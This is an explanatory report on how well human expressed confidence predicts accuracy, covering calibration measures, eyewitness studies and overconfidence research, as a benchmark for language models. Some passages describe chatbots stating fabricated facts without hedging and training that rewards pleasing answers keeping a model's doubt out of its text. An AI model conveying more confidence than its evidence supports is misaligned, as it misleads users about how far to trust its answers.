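# How well human confidence predicts accuracy, and what standard that sets for language models

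## What expressed confidence is and why people are the comparison

Expressed confidence is how sure a speaker sounds or says they are, in numbers, words or manner. People use it to decide what to believe. They respond differently to a mechanic who says "it's the alternator" than to one who says "could be the alternator". Psychologists have long studied how well expressed confidence predicts whether the speaker is right, in eyewitnesses, experts and ordinary people answering quiz questions. Computer scientists now study the same question in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer in sentences much like a person's.

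Suppose a woman writing a pub quiz asks her brother and then a chatbot for the capital of Australia. Her brother says "Sydney", and the chatbot answers "The capital of Australia is Sydney." Both answers are bare assertions, which are statements with no hedge (a word or phrase such as "I think" or "probably" that weakens commitment) or other mark of doubt. Both are also wrong, since the capital is Canberra, but she does not know that. She has to decide how much to trust each answer, and whether two matching answers should count for more than one. The chatbot's sentence comes from OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave and gives the sentence as an example of a violation.

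She has more evidence for judging her brother's answer than the chatbot's, which is only six words on a screen. She heard how quickly her brother answered, knows he has never been to Australia, and remembers the last time he was this sure of something.

### From evidence to belief

A listener's belief about an answer is the last link in a chain of four. The speaker has some evidence, such as a memory or something they saw or read. That evidence produces felt confidence, which is how likely the speaker privately thinks their answer is to be right. Felt confidence shapes expressed confidence. The listener then uses expressed confidence, along with whatever else she knows about the speaker, to judge how likely the answer is to be right. Any one of the four links can be faulty even when the other three are sound.

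Evidence can be out of date, as in another example from OpenAI's Model Spec, about the population of Paraguay. An assistant that relies on the 2022 census answers 6,109,644, while one that searches the web in January 2025 finds an estimate of about 6.97 million. Someone using an old almanac would make the same mistake. They would have good reason to feel sure and would report that feeling faithfully, and a listener would be sensible to believe them.

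A person can feel confident in a wrong answer even when they have seen evidence for the right one. The brother may have seen Canberra on a dozen maps, but Sydney comes to mind first because people talk about it more, and he feels certain because it came to mind easily. In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, Koriat (2008) proposed more generally that a person's confidence may follow how widely other people share an answer, rather than whether it is correct. The popular answer is usually correct, so the difference matters mainly for questions like the capital of Australia, where it is wrong.

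People can also express more or less confidence than they feel. *Private–public mappings in human prefrontal cortex* (Bang, Ershadmanesh and colleagues, 2020) gives two everyday examples. A politician who has doubts about a policy defends it with great confidence to keep voters' faith in her. An employee who is certain that his manager is wrong says so tentatively to avoid friction.

Bang and colleagues also designed an experiment to separate felt from expressed confidence. Twenty-eight volunteers watched a field of moving dots and judged whether it was drifting left or right. After each judgement, they learned which of four partners they had on that trial, then reported their confidence on a scale from 1 to 6. The pair's joint answer was whichever judgement came with higher confidence, the volunteer's or the partner's, and the experimenters promised money for correct joint answers. The partners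 were in fact simulations. The experimenters made them as accurate as the volunteer but varied how confident they were on average.

Under those rules, volunteers do best by matching their partner's average confidence, not by reporting the confidence they feel. A volunteer who always sounds surer than the partner will overrule the partner even when the partner is right, and one who always sounds less sure will never correct the partner's mistakes. The volunteers did shift toward their partner's level, reporting more confidence with a confident partner than with a diffident one for the same quality of dots. They had already judged the dots when they learned who the partner was, so the partner most likely changed what they reported and not what they felt.

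Researchers can't observe felt confidence directly, so Bang and colleagues had to estimate it. They worked out how far each volunteer's reports depended on the clarity of the dots, the time taken to decide and the identity of the partner, then calculated what the volunteer would have reported with the partner's influence set to zero. Most research on confidence faces some form of this problem, because researchers nearly always have only the confidence people express. When a study finds that "confidence" is a poor guide to accuracy, the fault may lie in the feeling or in the reporting, and whether anyone can tell which depends on the study's design.

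Finally, listeners can misread a speaker's confidence. A speaker may say "probably" to mean about 60 percent, and the listener may take it as almost a yes. Or the speaker may be right and say so plainly, but the listener rates them lower because they stammered. Misreading can also add to the error when speakers misreport their own confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an invented multiple-choice question. The model's internal calculations give answer C a probability of 0.46. The model then writes an explanation in favour of C, and a reader who sees only the explanation puts the chance that C is right at 0.95. The right answer is A. We can't tell from the reader's 0.95 how much of the excess confidence was in the explanation and how much the reader added.

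### Honesty, knowledge and fluency

The brother said what he thought, so he did not lie. A lie, as OpenAI's Model Spec uses the term, requires intent to state something untrue or to withhold something that matters. If he was at fault, the fault was in how confident he felt, and urging him to be more honest would not fix it. By contrast, a salesman who privately gives an old boiler even odds of lasting the winter but tells the buyer "it'll see you through, no question" has misled the buyer, even if the boiler survives.

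The constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models puts both requirements in a single item. Claude should hold degrees of uncertainty that fit the evidence and avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has". The brother fails only the first requirement, while the salesman fails the second but may well meet the first. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use "honest mistakes" for the confident errors a model still makes when it reports its own uncertainty faithfully. They think only more knowledge can remove those errors.

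People can also sound confident without claiming to believe what they say. Anthropic distinguishes sincere assertions, in which a speaker puts something forward as true, from performative ones, which both sides understand are not the speaker's own view. A persuasive essay written on request will sound certain throughout, but its tone isn't evidence of how likely its claims are to be right, so this report considers only sincere assertions.

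Confidence also differs from knowledge. Yona and colleagues describe two ways to make a model more reliable about facts: developers can expand what it knows, or they can improve its awareness of what it does and doesn't know. The same distinction applies to people. A friend who knows forty capitals and says "no idea" about the rest is in one respect a better source than a friend who knows a hundred and will name a city for any country. The second friend gives more right answers, but the listener cannot tell which ones are right.

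Fluency is perhaps the easiest to mistake for confidence, because well-informed people often speak smoothly and specifically. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a plausible title and a year, but no two answers agreed, and none had the title or the year right. A person who didn't know would probably have stumbled, since speech tends to show the effort of searching for an answer, but the chatbots' text showed no sign of it. Kalai and colleagues compare this to students bluffing in written exams. A student with no idea of the date writes "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn", and the precision suggests that the writer looked something up.

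### How a language model can express confidence

A language model is a program that produces text according to probabilities it has learned from other text. Kalai and colleagues divide its training into two stages. In pretraining, the model learns the distribution of language from a very large body of writing, which gives it grammar, facts and many errors. In post-training, developers refine the model, partly to make it more helpful and to reduce falsehoods. To answer a question, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words or pieces of words, adds one of them to the answer, and repeats the process.

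Researchers can use those probabilities as a counterpart to felt confidence. The comparison does not depend on whether a model feels anything, so "internal confidence" is a safer name for this counterpart. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, describe several ways to measure it. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read the probability the model gives to each option. On an open question, the researcher can feed the model's answer back, ask whether it is true or false, and take the probability of "true". The researcher can also ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Steyvers and Peters point out that this last method resembles a theory of human confidence, in which people feel sure to the extent that the candidate answers they generate in their heads agree.

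Kalai and colleagues asked a leading model of 2025 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. On three separate attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. He was born in the autumn, so all three dates were wrong. Each answer stated a date without hedging, and a reader would have to compare several answers to see how little basis the model had for any of them.

None of these measures directly shows how much doubt is warranted. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare a model's internal probabilities with the score from 0 to 10 that it gives when asked how sure it is. They warn against treating the probabilities as the correct amount of doubt, since these can themselves be too high or too low. They treat the two measures as separate and ask how well one is reflected in the other, the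 same question Bang and colleagues studied in their volunteers.

Users of a chatbot normally see none of this. They see only text, which can express confidence through a plain statement, a hedge, a stated percentage, or a refusal to answer. OpenAI's Model Spec gives instructions for all four. The model should say "I don't know" or something similar when it has no leading guess, and use phrases such as "I think" or "It might be" when its guess has a decent chance of being wrong. It should give percentages only if the user or developer asks for them. Rounding can also express uncertainty. An unsure model may say that "over 100 species" went extinct in the last ice age, but not "127 species". A refusal doesn't always express doubt, since a model that declines to discuss confidential instructions is following a rule.

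The plain statement is the hardest of the four to interpret. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, count the absence of a hedge as a marker, alongside "perhaps" and "it is likely". That seems correct, though the absence means something only if the speaker hedges at other times. If the brother says everything flatly, his sister can't tell from a flat "Sydney" how sure he is. OpenAI's ranking of outcomes treats a plain statement as a kind of bet. From best to worst, the outcomes are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't show how much better each outcome is than the next, so it isn't enough to determine how sure a model should be before it drops the hedge.

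*Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, a column for psychology teachers from the Association for Psychological Science, describes two reasons a model might state a falsehood without hedging. The model may have failed to detect that the answer was doubtful, which is the brother's failure. Or its internal probabilities may have reflected the doubt, but training that rewards pleasing answers kept it out of the text, which is closer to the politician's failure.

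### Why people are the comparison

The comparison with people has a practical basis because readers interpret a chatbot's words using habits they formed by listening to other people. About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42 percent of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited by McQue (2026) in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. When a chatbot says "probably", these readers have no way to interpret the word except as they would if a person had said it. Liu and Cohan raise the possibility that a model might consistently use "perhaps" when its internal confidence is high. A researcher could work out what the model meant, but an ordinary reader would take the word in its usual sense and be misled.

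Another reason to compare models with people is that someone who does not ask a chatbot will often ask a brother, a doctor or a colleague instead. It would be odd to fault a machine for a weakness that those people have to a greater degree. Researchers also make this comparison. Yona and colleagues say that we value a doctor for distinguishing a diagnosis she is certain of from a hypothesis she is still testing, and they want models to do the same. Kalai and colleagues write that people learn the value of admitting doubt outside school, from hard experience, whereas the tests that developers use on models mostly give no credit for "I don't know".

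The first question is when human confidence predicts accuracy. It covers calibration (whether people who say they are 80 percent sure are right 80 percent of the time) and discrimination (whether they are surer when right than when wrong). The answer may well differ between a witness at a police lineup and a friend at a quiz. The second question is whether human performance sets the right bar for models. The human baseline is the human performance we compare a model's expressed confidence with, and the choice of baseline matters a good deal, since a weather forecaster and a brother guessing at capitals would make very different ones. Even with the right people chosen, matching them might not be enough, because the brother gave his wrong answer to one person who knows him, while a chatbot may give the same answer to thousands of strangers.

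## How the link between confidence and accuracy is measured

Suppose Ruth answers 1,000 quiz questions and says after each answer how likely it is to be right. She says 60 percent for half of them and 80 percent for the other half. Of the 500 answers she gave 60 percent, 300 are right, and of the 500 she gave 80 percent, 400 are right. Her stated confidence therefore matches her accuracy exactly at both levels, yet the correlation between her confidence and her correctness is only about 0.22. For years psychologists and courts took correlations of that size, and some nearly twice as large, as a sign that confidence is a very poor guide to accuracy.

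Ruth's calibration is perfect, but her discrimination is weak because she gave many of her wrong answers the higher confidence rating. Most disputes over how well confidence predicts accuracy depend on which of these two properties a researcher measured. Measuring either one requires many answers. A witness to a crime usually makes only one identification, so researchers pool the witnesses in a study, and the results describe the group rather than any one person.

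### Calibration curves and their summaries

To draw a calibration curve, a researcher groups answers by stated confidence, calculates the share that are correct at each level, and plots that share against the confidence. With perfect calibration, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that people were right less often than they said they would be.

Overconfidence is average confidence minus average accuracy, which summarizes the curve in one number. Ruth's is zero, since both averages are 70 percent. If she had said 80 and 100 percent about the same answers, her average confidence would have been 90 percent and her overconfidence 20 points. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) apply this formula from psychology to chatbots, whose average confidence was 88 percent and average accuracy 79 percent.

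An average of zero can also come from errors that cancel. Imagine that Ruth had said 50 percent where she was right 60 percent of the time, and 90 percent where she was right 80 percent of the time. Her average confidence would still be 70 percent and her overconfidence still zero, though both of her numbers would be off by ten points. Computer scientists mostly use a measure that prevents this cancelling, called expected calibration error. They group answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, drop the sign, and average the gaps according to how many answers each bin holds:

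expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

This gives 0.10 for the distorted numbers and zero for Ruth's real ones. Because the result has no sign, it doesn't show whether a speaker was too confident or not confident enough, so Michael and colleagues also report overconfidence.

The result also depends on how wide the bins are. If a researcher put all the distorted answers into one bin from 50 to 100 percent, the errors would cancel again and the score would fall to zero. Very narrow bins may hold so few answers that luck alone produces a gap. A perfectly calibrated person who gives ten answers at 80 percent will get exactly eight right only about 30 percent of the time. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* discusses problems that earlier researchers had found with binned errors and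 proposes cumulative measures, which track how far the accumulated gap between predictions and outcomes moves from zero.

### The Brier score

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, needs no bins. For each answer, take the stated confidence as a number between 0 and 1, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. A right answer at 60 percent costs Ruth 0.16 and a wrong one 0.36, while at 80 percent the costs are 0.04 and 0.64. Over all her answers:

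(300 × 0.16 + 200 × 0.36 + 400 × 0.04 + 100 × 0.64) / 1,000 = 0.20

On its own, 0.20 is hard to interpret. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, a guide for psychologists studying how people judge their own thinking, set out a way to split it into parts:

Brier score = base uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Base uncertainty depends only on how often Ruth was right. It is the overall share of right answers times the share of wrong ones, which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each confidence level and the accuracy at that level, which for Ruth is zero. Discrimination (forecasters call it resolution) is the average squared gap between the accuracy at each level and the overall accuracy. Ruth's accuracy was 0.6 at one level and 0.8 at the other, each 0.1 away from 0.7, so her discrimination is 0.01. Adding the first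 two parts and subtracting discrimination gives 0.21 + 0 − 0.01 = 0.20.

So nearly all of Ruth's score reflects the difficulty of the quiz, which makes Brier scores from different sets of questions hard to compare. A player on an easier quiz who is right 90 percent of the time and says "90 percent" every time scores 0.09, less than half of Ruth's 0.20, even though the player's stated confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

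Unlike expected calibration error, the Brier score gives a speaker the best expected result only if they state the probability they actually believe. If Ruth thinks an answer has a 60 percent chance of being right and says so, her expected penalty is 0.24. If she says 80 percent, it rises to 0.28. Under expected calibration error, she could say 70 percent about every answer, ignoring what she knows about which ones are less certain, and still keep her error of zero.

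### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Researchers can also measure discrimination using only the order of the confidence values. For Ruth, they would pair each of her 700 right answers with each of her 300 wrong ones, making 210,000 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 80,000 pairs, the wrong answer does in 30,000, and the two are tied in the other 100,000.

Memory researchers have long favoured gamma, which leaves out the ties. It is the number of pairs in which the right answer had more confidence, minus the number in which the wrong answer did, divided by the sum of the two. Here that is (80,000 − 30,000) / 110,000, or about 0.45. The area under the curve counts each tie as half a success, which gives (80,000 + 50,000) / 210,000, or about 0.62. Steyvers and Peters explain it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen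 wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it, for every possible cut-off. A cut-off that admits only the answers Ruth gave with 80 percent confidence includes 57 percent of her right answers and 33 percent of her wrong ones.

Because gamma leaves out ties, it can greatly overstate how well confidence tracks accuracy. Suppose a player says "50 percent" about 999 answers and "certain" about one, which is right. In every untied pair, the right answer then has the higher confidence, so gamma is a perfect 1, while the area under the curve barely exceeds 0.5. Fleming and Lau raise a related objection: gamma changes with a person's general tendency to give high or low ratings, so a difference in temperament can look like a difference in self-knowledge. *Measuring metacognitive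 performance* lists independence from that tendency as one of the main advantages of the area under the curve.

The advantage is smaller in practice. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on large existing datasets. Recoding people's ratings towards the high end of the scale raised the area under the curve by about half a standard deviation and lowered gamma by slightly more.

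People's skill at the task has a much larger effect. Fleming and Lau describe someone who performs a two-choice task at chance. Their right answers are lucky guesses, so even perfect self-knowledge couldn't help them tell which answers were right. A person who sees or remembers more has more evidence on which to base their confidence, so they will seem better at judging themselves even if they use that evidence no more skilfully. Psychologists introduced meta-d′ to separate self-monitoring from ability at the task. It builds on d′, a standard measure of how well someone tells two kinds of stimulus apart, such as dots drifting left and dots drifting right. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer, who uses all the available evidence when rating confidence, would need to produce this person's ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the person's actual d′ shows how much of the evidence their confidence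 ratings reflect. A ratio of 1 means they reflect all of it, and 0.7 means they reflect 70 percent.

Rahnev's data support the worry that these measures partly reflect ability at the task. Gamma, the area under the curve and the plain correlation all rose steeply as the task got easier, by 1.3 to 3 standard deviations, and so did meta-d′. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ removed most of the effect but slightly overcorrected. The ratio was still a poor guide to lasting differences between people, because even with 400 trials per estimate, a person's ratios on different days agreed only modestly.

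The ratio also requires a task with two choices. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, could use it on GPT-5 and two other models because they set tasks such as deciding whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. Ruth's quiz questions don't offer two choices, and neither do most questions that people ask a chatbot. In an early version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) used the ratio on open-ended trivia. He replaced it after realising that on such questions the calculation forces the ratio close to 1 however well the model monitors itself. His new measure, from information theory, is the fraction by which knowing the confidence reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right. For Ruth that fraction is about 4 percent.

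### Why a low correlation misled people about witnesses

The correlation coefficient is older and more familiar than any of these measures. To compute it, a researcher codes each answer as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and correlates those codes with the confidence ratings. (Statisticians call this a point-biserial correlation, because one of the two variables has only two values.) By definition,

correlation = covariance of confidence and correctness / (spread of confidence × spread of correctness)

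where "spread" means standard deviation. Perfect calibration simplifies this a great deal. Among all the answers at a given confidence, the average correctness equals that confidence. In working out the covariance we can therefore put confidence in the place of correctness, and the covariance of confidence with itself is just its spread squared. One of the two factors then cancels with the denominator:

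correlation under perfect calibration = spread of confidence / spread of correctness

Ruth's ratings all lie 0.10 from their average, so their spread is 0.10. The spread of correctness is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3, about 0.458. Dividing the spread of her ratings by the spread of correctness gives about 0.22.

So a calibrated speaker's correlation depends on how widely their confidence varies. If Ruth had said 50 and 90 percent, and been right exactly that often, her correlation would have doubled to 0.44. It could reach 1 only if she gave every right answer a confidence of 100 percent and every wrong answer 0 percent. Her actual correlation of 0.22, when squared, is about 0.05, which equals her discrimination of 0.01 divided by her base uncertainty of 0.21, both terms of the Brier score.

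Juslin, Olsson and Winman brought this argument to eyewitness research in 1996. They showed that the correlation could be low even among perfectly calibrated witnesses, depending on how their ratings were distributed over the scale, and they urged researchers to plot accuracy at each level of confidence instead. Until then, and for some time afterwards, researchers mostly relied on the correlation and concluded that confidence and accuracy were weakly related or unrelated (Tekin, Lin and Roediger, 2018, *The relationship between confidence and accuracy with verbal and verbal + numeric confidence scales*).

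In the late 1970s, studies in which volunteers watched a staged crime and then viewed a lineup found correlations of only 0 to 0.20 between confidence and accuracy. Those studies combined witnesses who picked someone with witnesses who said the culprit was not there. In *Choosing, Confidence, and Accuracy*, Sporer, Penrod and colleagues (1995) separated the two groups across 30 studies and found a consistently higher correlation, averaging 0.41, among "choosers", the witnesses who picked someone. In every study, the choosers who were right had been more confident on average than those who were wrong. The correlation for choosers is the one that matters in court, because only choosers go on to testify against the person they picked.

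Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, describe how that finding was received. A correlation of 0.41 is between medium and large by psychologists' conventions. Yet papers from 2012 and 2013 cited Sporer and colleagues as evidence that confidence was a poor predictor of accuracy, or only weakly related to it. In 2012 the Connecticut Supreme Court wrote that courts across the country accepted "at best a weak correlation" between the two.

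Ruth's arithmetic shows that a correlation of 0.41 can reflect a large difference in accuracy. A calibrated group that is right 70 percent of the time would have this correlation if it gave half its answers with about 51 percent confidence and half with about 89 percent. Nearly half of the less confident answers would be wrong, against roughly one in nine of the more confident ones, a difference that would surely matter to a juror. Wixted and Wells make the same point with invented ratings from 30 witnesses, whose correlation is 0.36. Witnesses at the top of the five-point scale are right 80 percent of the time and those at the bottom 33 percent. They also cite real data from a mock-crime study with correlations of 0.32 and 0.36, in which accuracy ran from about 27 percent at the lowest confidence to 85 percent at the highest.

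They attribute part of the confusion to how researchers often measured the link, which was to compare the average confidence of witnesses who were right with that of witnesses who were wrong. A court has to work in the other direction, because it knows how confident a witness was and wants to estimate how accurate the witness is. The two comparisons can give very different impressions of the same data. Ruth's average confidence was 71 percent when she was right and 67 percent when she was wrong, which looks like almost no difference. Yet her error rate was 40 percent when she was less confident and 20 percent when she was more confident.

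The argument shows only that a low correlation is compatible with good calibration. To find out whether witnesses are well calibrated, researchers had to plot the curves, and they later turned to a further measure, suspect-identification accuracy (the share of identifications of the police suspect in which the suspect is guilty). Wixted and Wells also slightly overstate the point when they write that the relationship between confidence and accuracy "could not possibly be stronger" than under perfect calibration, because the version of Ruth who says 50 and 90 percent is no better calibrated than the real one but is much more useful to listen to. The real Ruth's 0.22 accurately describes how weakly she discriminates, but people were wrong to treat figures like it as a verdict on whether her "80 percent" could be believed.

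### A useless speaker and an overconfident one

Two more players, Colin and Dora, show how far the measures can diverge. They take the same quiz and, like Ruth, each get 700 answers right. Colin says "70 percent" every time. Dora says "100 percent" whenever she is right and "99 percent" whenever she is wrong, a pattern that Servajean and Servajean use as an example. The table also includes Ruth's answers with 20 points added to each rating.

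| Speaker | Overconfidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Gamma | Area under the curve | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (60% and 80%) | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Ruth, 20 points higher | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Colin (always 70%) | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | undefined | 0.50 | undefined |
| Dora (100% and 99%) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

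Colin's calibration is as good as Ruth's, and his Brier score is only 0.01 worse. But his confidence never varies, so nobody can use his ratings to decide which answers to check. Gamma and the correlation are also undefined for him, because both formulas give zero divided by zero. Cacioli raises the same concern about language models, using two hypothetical ones. The first always outputs 90 percent confidence and is right 90 percent of the time. The second is right on 80 percent of questions, and outputs 95 percent when it is right and 60 percent when it is wrong. A developer choosing by expected calibration error would pick the first, which scores 0 against the second's 0.16, though only the second's confidence helps users tell which answers to trust. The second has the better Brier score, 0.074 against 0.090.

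Yes-or-no ratings have the same problem. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that answers 80 percent of questions correctly and always says "yes" when asked whether it knows the answer. If those replies are scored as right or wrong, the model appears to be 80 percent accurate about its own knowledge, even though it has no self-knowledge. Counting how often it says "yes" about questions it got wrong exposes this, because it does so every time.

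Dora is the reverse of Colin. Her ratings differ by only one point, but they separate her right answers from her wrong ones perfectly, so her gamma, area under the curve and correlation are all perfect too. She is also very overconfident, and her Brier score is worse than Colin's. Fleming and Lau give a less extreme example, a woman who is right 60 percent of the time and says 90 percent about her right answers and 80 percent about her errors. Spreading her ratings further apart would not improve her discrimination, as they suggest it would, because their formula for discrimination depends on the accuracy at each level of confidence, and hers is already 100 percent at one level and zero at the other.

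A friend who had kept score for a few weeks could learn that Dora is wrong whenever she says "99 percent," and would then know exactly which of her answers to reject. Keeping score would not help the friend get any more information from Colin's confidence. A stranger who took Dora at her word would accept all 300 of her wrong answers, whereas Colin would at least have warned him to expect about three mistakes in every ten. If Dora expressed her confidence in words instead of numbers, her "100" and her "99" would probably sound the same, and then even the friend could not tell her right answers from her wrong ones.

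## Overconfidence in everyday knowledge and what produces it

In the 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff showed volunteers twelve children's drawings and asked them to judge whether each came from Europe or Asia and to estimate the chance, from 50 to 100 percent, that each answer was right. The volunteers were right 53 percent of the time, which is about chance, but their average confidence was 68 percent. Other volunteers read market reports on twelve stocks and predicted whether each would rise or fall. They were right 47 percent of the time, and their average confidence was 65 percent (Plous, *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, 1993).

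People did better when they had relevant information. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), the first version of a review published in 1982, describes a test in which people judged whether each of ten handwriting samples was by a European or an American. Those who had first studied ten similar samples labeled with the writer's origin were right 71 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for those who had studied unlabeled samples. The first group's confidence was also much closer to its accuracy.

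People were usually somewhat overconfident when answering general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) give typical figures. When people were 70 percent confident, about 60 percent of their answers were right, and when they were 90 percent confident, about 75 percent were right. Even when they were certain, they were wrong about one time in five. Asking for odds instead of percentages made little difference. According to Plous, people who put the odds at 100 to 1 in their favour were right 73 percent of the time.

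The gap between confidence and accuracy depends heavily on difficulty. Across 16 experiments by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, the share of right answers ranged from 43 to 92 percent, while average confidence ranged only from 65 to 86 percent. People lowered their confidence for harder questions, but by much too little. Psychologists call this pattern, in which people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, the hard-easy effect. In these experiments, people went from overconfident to underconfident at the point where they answered about 80 percent of questions correctly.

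Sorting questions by difficulty after seeing the answers can create such a pattern by itself, because some questions end up in the hard group by chance. To check for this, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff used questions from an earlier test to make two new tests, giving 50 hard questions to 48 new people and 50 easy ones to 45 others. The calibration curves were essentially the same as before.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

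"Overconfidence" has so far meant average confidence minus average accuracy, but researchers also use the word in other ways. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three kinds. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student gets three questions right on a ten-question quiz but thinks she got five. Overplacement is ranking yourself too high, as when she thinks she came top of the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure of what you believe, as when she is 90 percent sure of each of many beliefs but right about far fewer than 90 percent of them.

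A confidence rating on a single two-choice question can't separate overestimation from overprecision. Someone who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur is also overestimating her chance of a right answer. Moore and Healy therefore asked people about their scores on whole quizzes. Eighty-two people at Carnegie Mellon University each took 18 ten-question quizzes, six easy, six medium and six hard. After each quiz, they gave a probability for every possible score from 0 to 10, first for themselves and then for a randomly chosen earlier participant. Moore and Healy paid them more for accurate predictions.

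| Quiz | Actual score | Estimated score | Error in own score | Error in lead over the other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

The last column is the lead people thought they had over the other person, minus their actual lead. On hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores but wrongly thought the other person had beaten them. On easy quizzes, both errors reversed. A researcher could therefore show that people are overconfident with either kind of quiz by choosing what to measure.

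Overprecision did not reverse. Moore and Healy found that the range of scores to which each person gave about 90 percent probability contained the actual score only 73 percent of the time. This rate was lowest before people had seen the quiz, at 55 percent, and reached 86 percent once they had taken it. People had some idea of their own ignorance, since those whose estimates were furthest off gave the widest ranges. Questions about quantities, such as the length of the Nile, produce larger errors. Plous reports that in the 1982 review, people gave ranges they were 98 percent sure contained the answer, but across nearly 15,000 judgements, 32 percent of the answers fell outside.

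### Vanity and noise

The wish to think well of oneself does not fully explain how people misjudge their performance. It could explain why they overestimate their scores on hard quizzes, but not why they underestimate their scores on easy ones or believe that a stranger beat them on a hard one. Moore and Healy cite a study in which the average student estimated a 6 percent chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. Even drivers, the usual example of self-flattery, fit the pattern. Experienced drivers think they are better than average, while beginners, who still find driving hard, think they are worse. Hilton et al. (2011), in *Do positive illusions predict overconfidence in judgment?*, also found that difficulty affected overprecision and self-ranking in different ways, which makes it harder to explain both by vanity.

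People seem to have believed the odds they gave, and were not merely showing off to the experimenter. Plous describes an experiment in which researchers offered 19 people real bets on answers to which they had given odds of 50 to 1 or better. Thirteen accepted, although 12 percent of those answers were wrong. Plous also cites a 1974 study by Joan Sieber as evidence that overconfidence grows when more is at stake, but Lichtenstein and colleagues thought her data were too limited to support a firm conclusion. Vanity may well matter more when people judge themselves on qualities they prize, such as kindness, than when they answer trivia questions.

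Moore and Healy's own explanation needs no vanity. Someone who has just finished a quiz has only a rough impression of how it went. If it went much worse than she expected, she can reasonably suppose that the impression is partly mistaken, and settle on something in between:

estimated score = w × score expected beforehand + (1 − w) × score it felt like

The weight w is larger when the impression is less reliable. Before the quizzes, people expected to score 5.36 on average. If their impressions were right on average, the estimate of 1.50 on hard quizzes implies a w of about 0.17, and the estimate of 8.64 on easy ones implies a w of about 0.06. This difference makes sense because people usually know when they have got an easy question right. They know much less about how someone else did, so their estimates of the other person stay closer to 5.36, and on a hard quiz they overestimate the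 other person even more than themselves.

Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu made a related argument about random error in 1994. Suppose Ruth, the quiz player from the last section, privately gives each answer in a batch a 70 percent chance of being right, and 70 percent of them are right. But when she has to name a number, she says 50, 70 or 90 percent at random. Her answers will be right 70 percent of the time whichever number she names, so a calibration curve will show her as overconfident when she says 90 and underconfident when she says 50, even though her private judgements are perfectly calibrated.

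Her average is still 70 percent, so this kind of noise doesn't make her overconfident overall. Near the ends of the scale, however, noise can shift the average. People who were purely guessing about the children's drawings could not go below 50 percent, so any slip raised their average, and people who are nearly certain can slip only downwards. That would produce a hard-easy effect without any bias in felt confidence. But the slips would have to average about 15 points to account entirely for the drawings result, which is a lot of noise. Moore and Healy acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain overprecision either.

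The same reasoning weakens a famous finding about unskilled people. In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that students in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic stood on average at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd. They argued that people who lack the skill to answer well also lack the skill to notice their mistakes. But the weakest students would look the most overconfident even if all students were equally unable to judge how they did. If everyone in a class guessed the 60th percentile, the bottom quarter, whose average standing is about the 12th percentile by definition, would overrate themselves by about 48 points, and the top quarter would underrate themselves by about 28.

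Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller made this objection in 2002, adding that most people rate themselves somewhat above average to begin with. In 2006 Katherine Burson, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman found that on difficult tasks, where people of all abilities rate themselves low, the best performers misjudged their standing more than the worst did. Unskilled people may still be worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but a gap between actual and guessed rank is not enough to show this. Researchers have to measure that ability directly, for instance with the measures of discrimination in the last section.

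### Unfair questions

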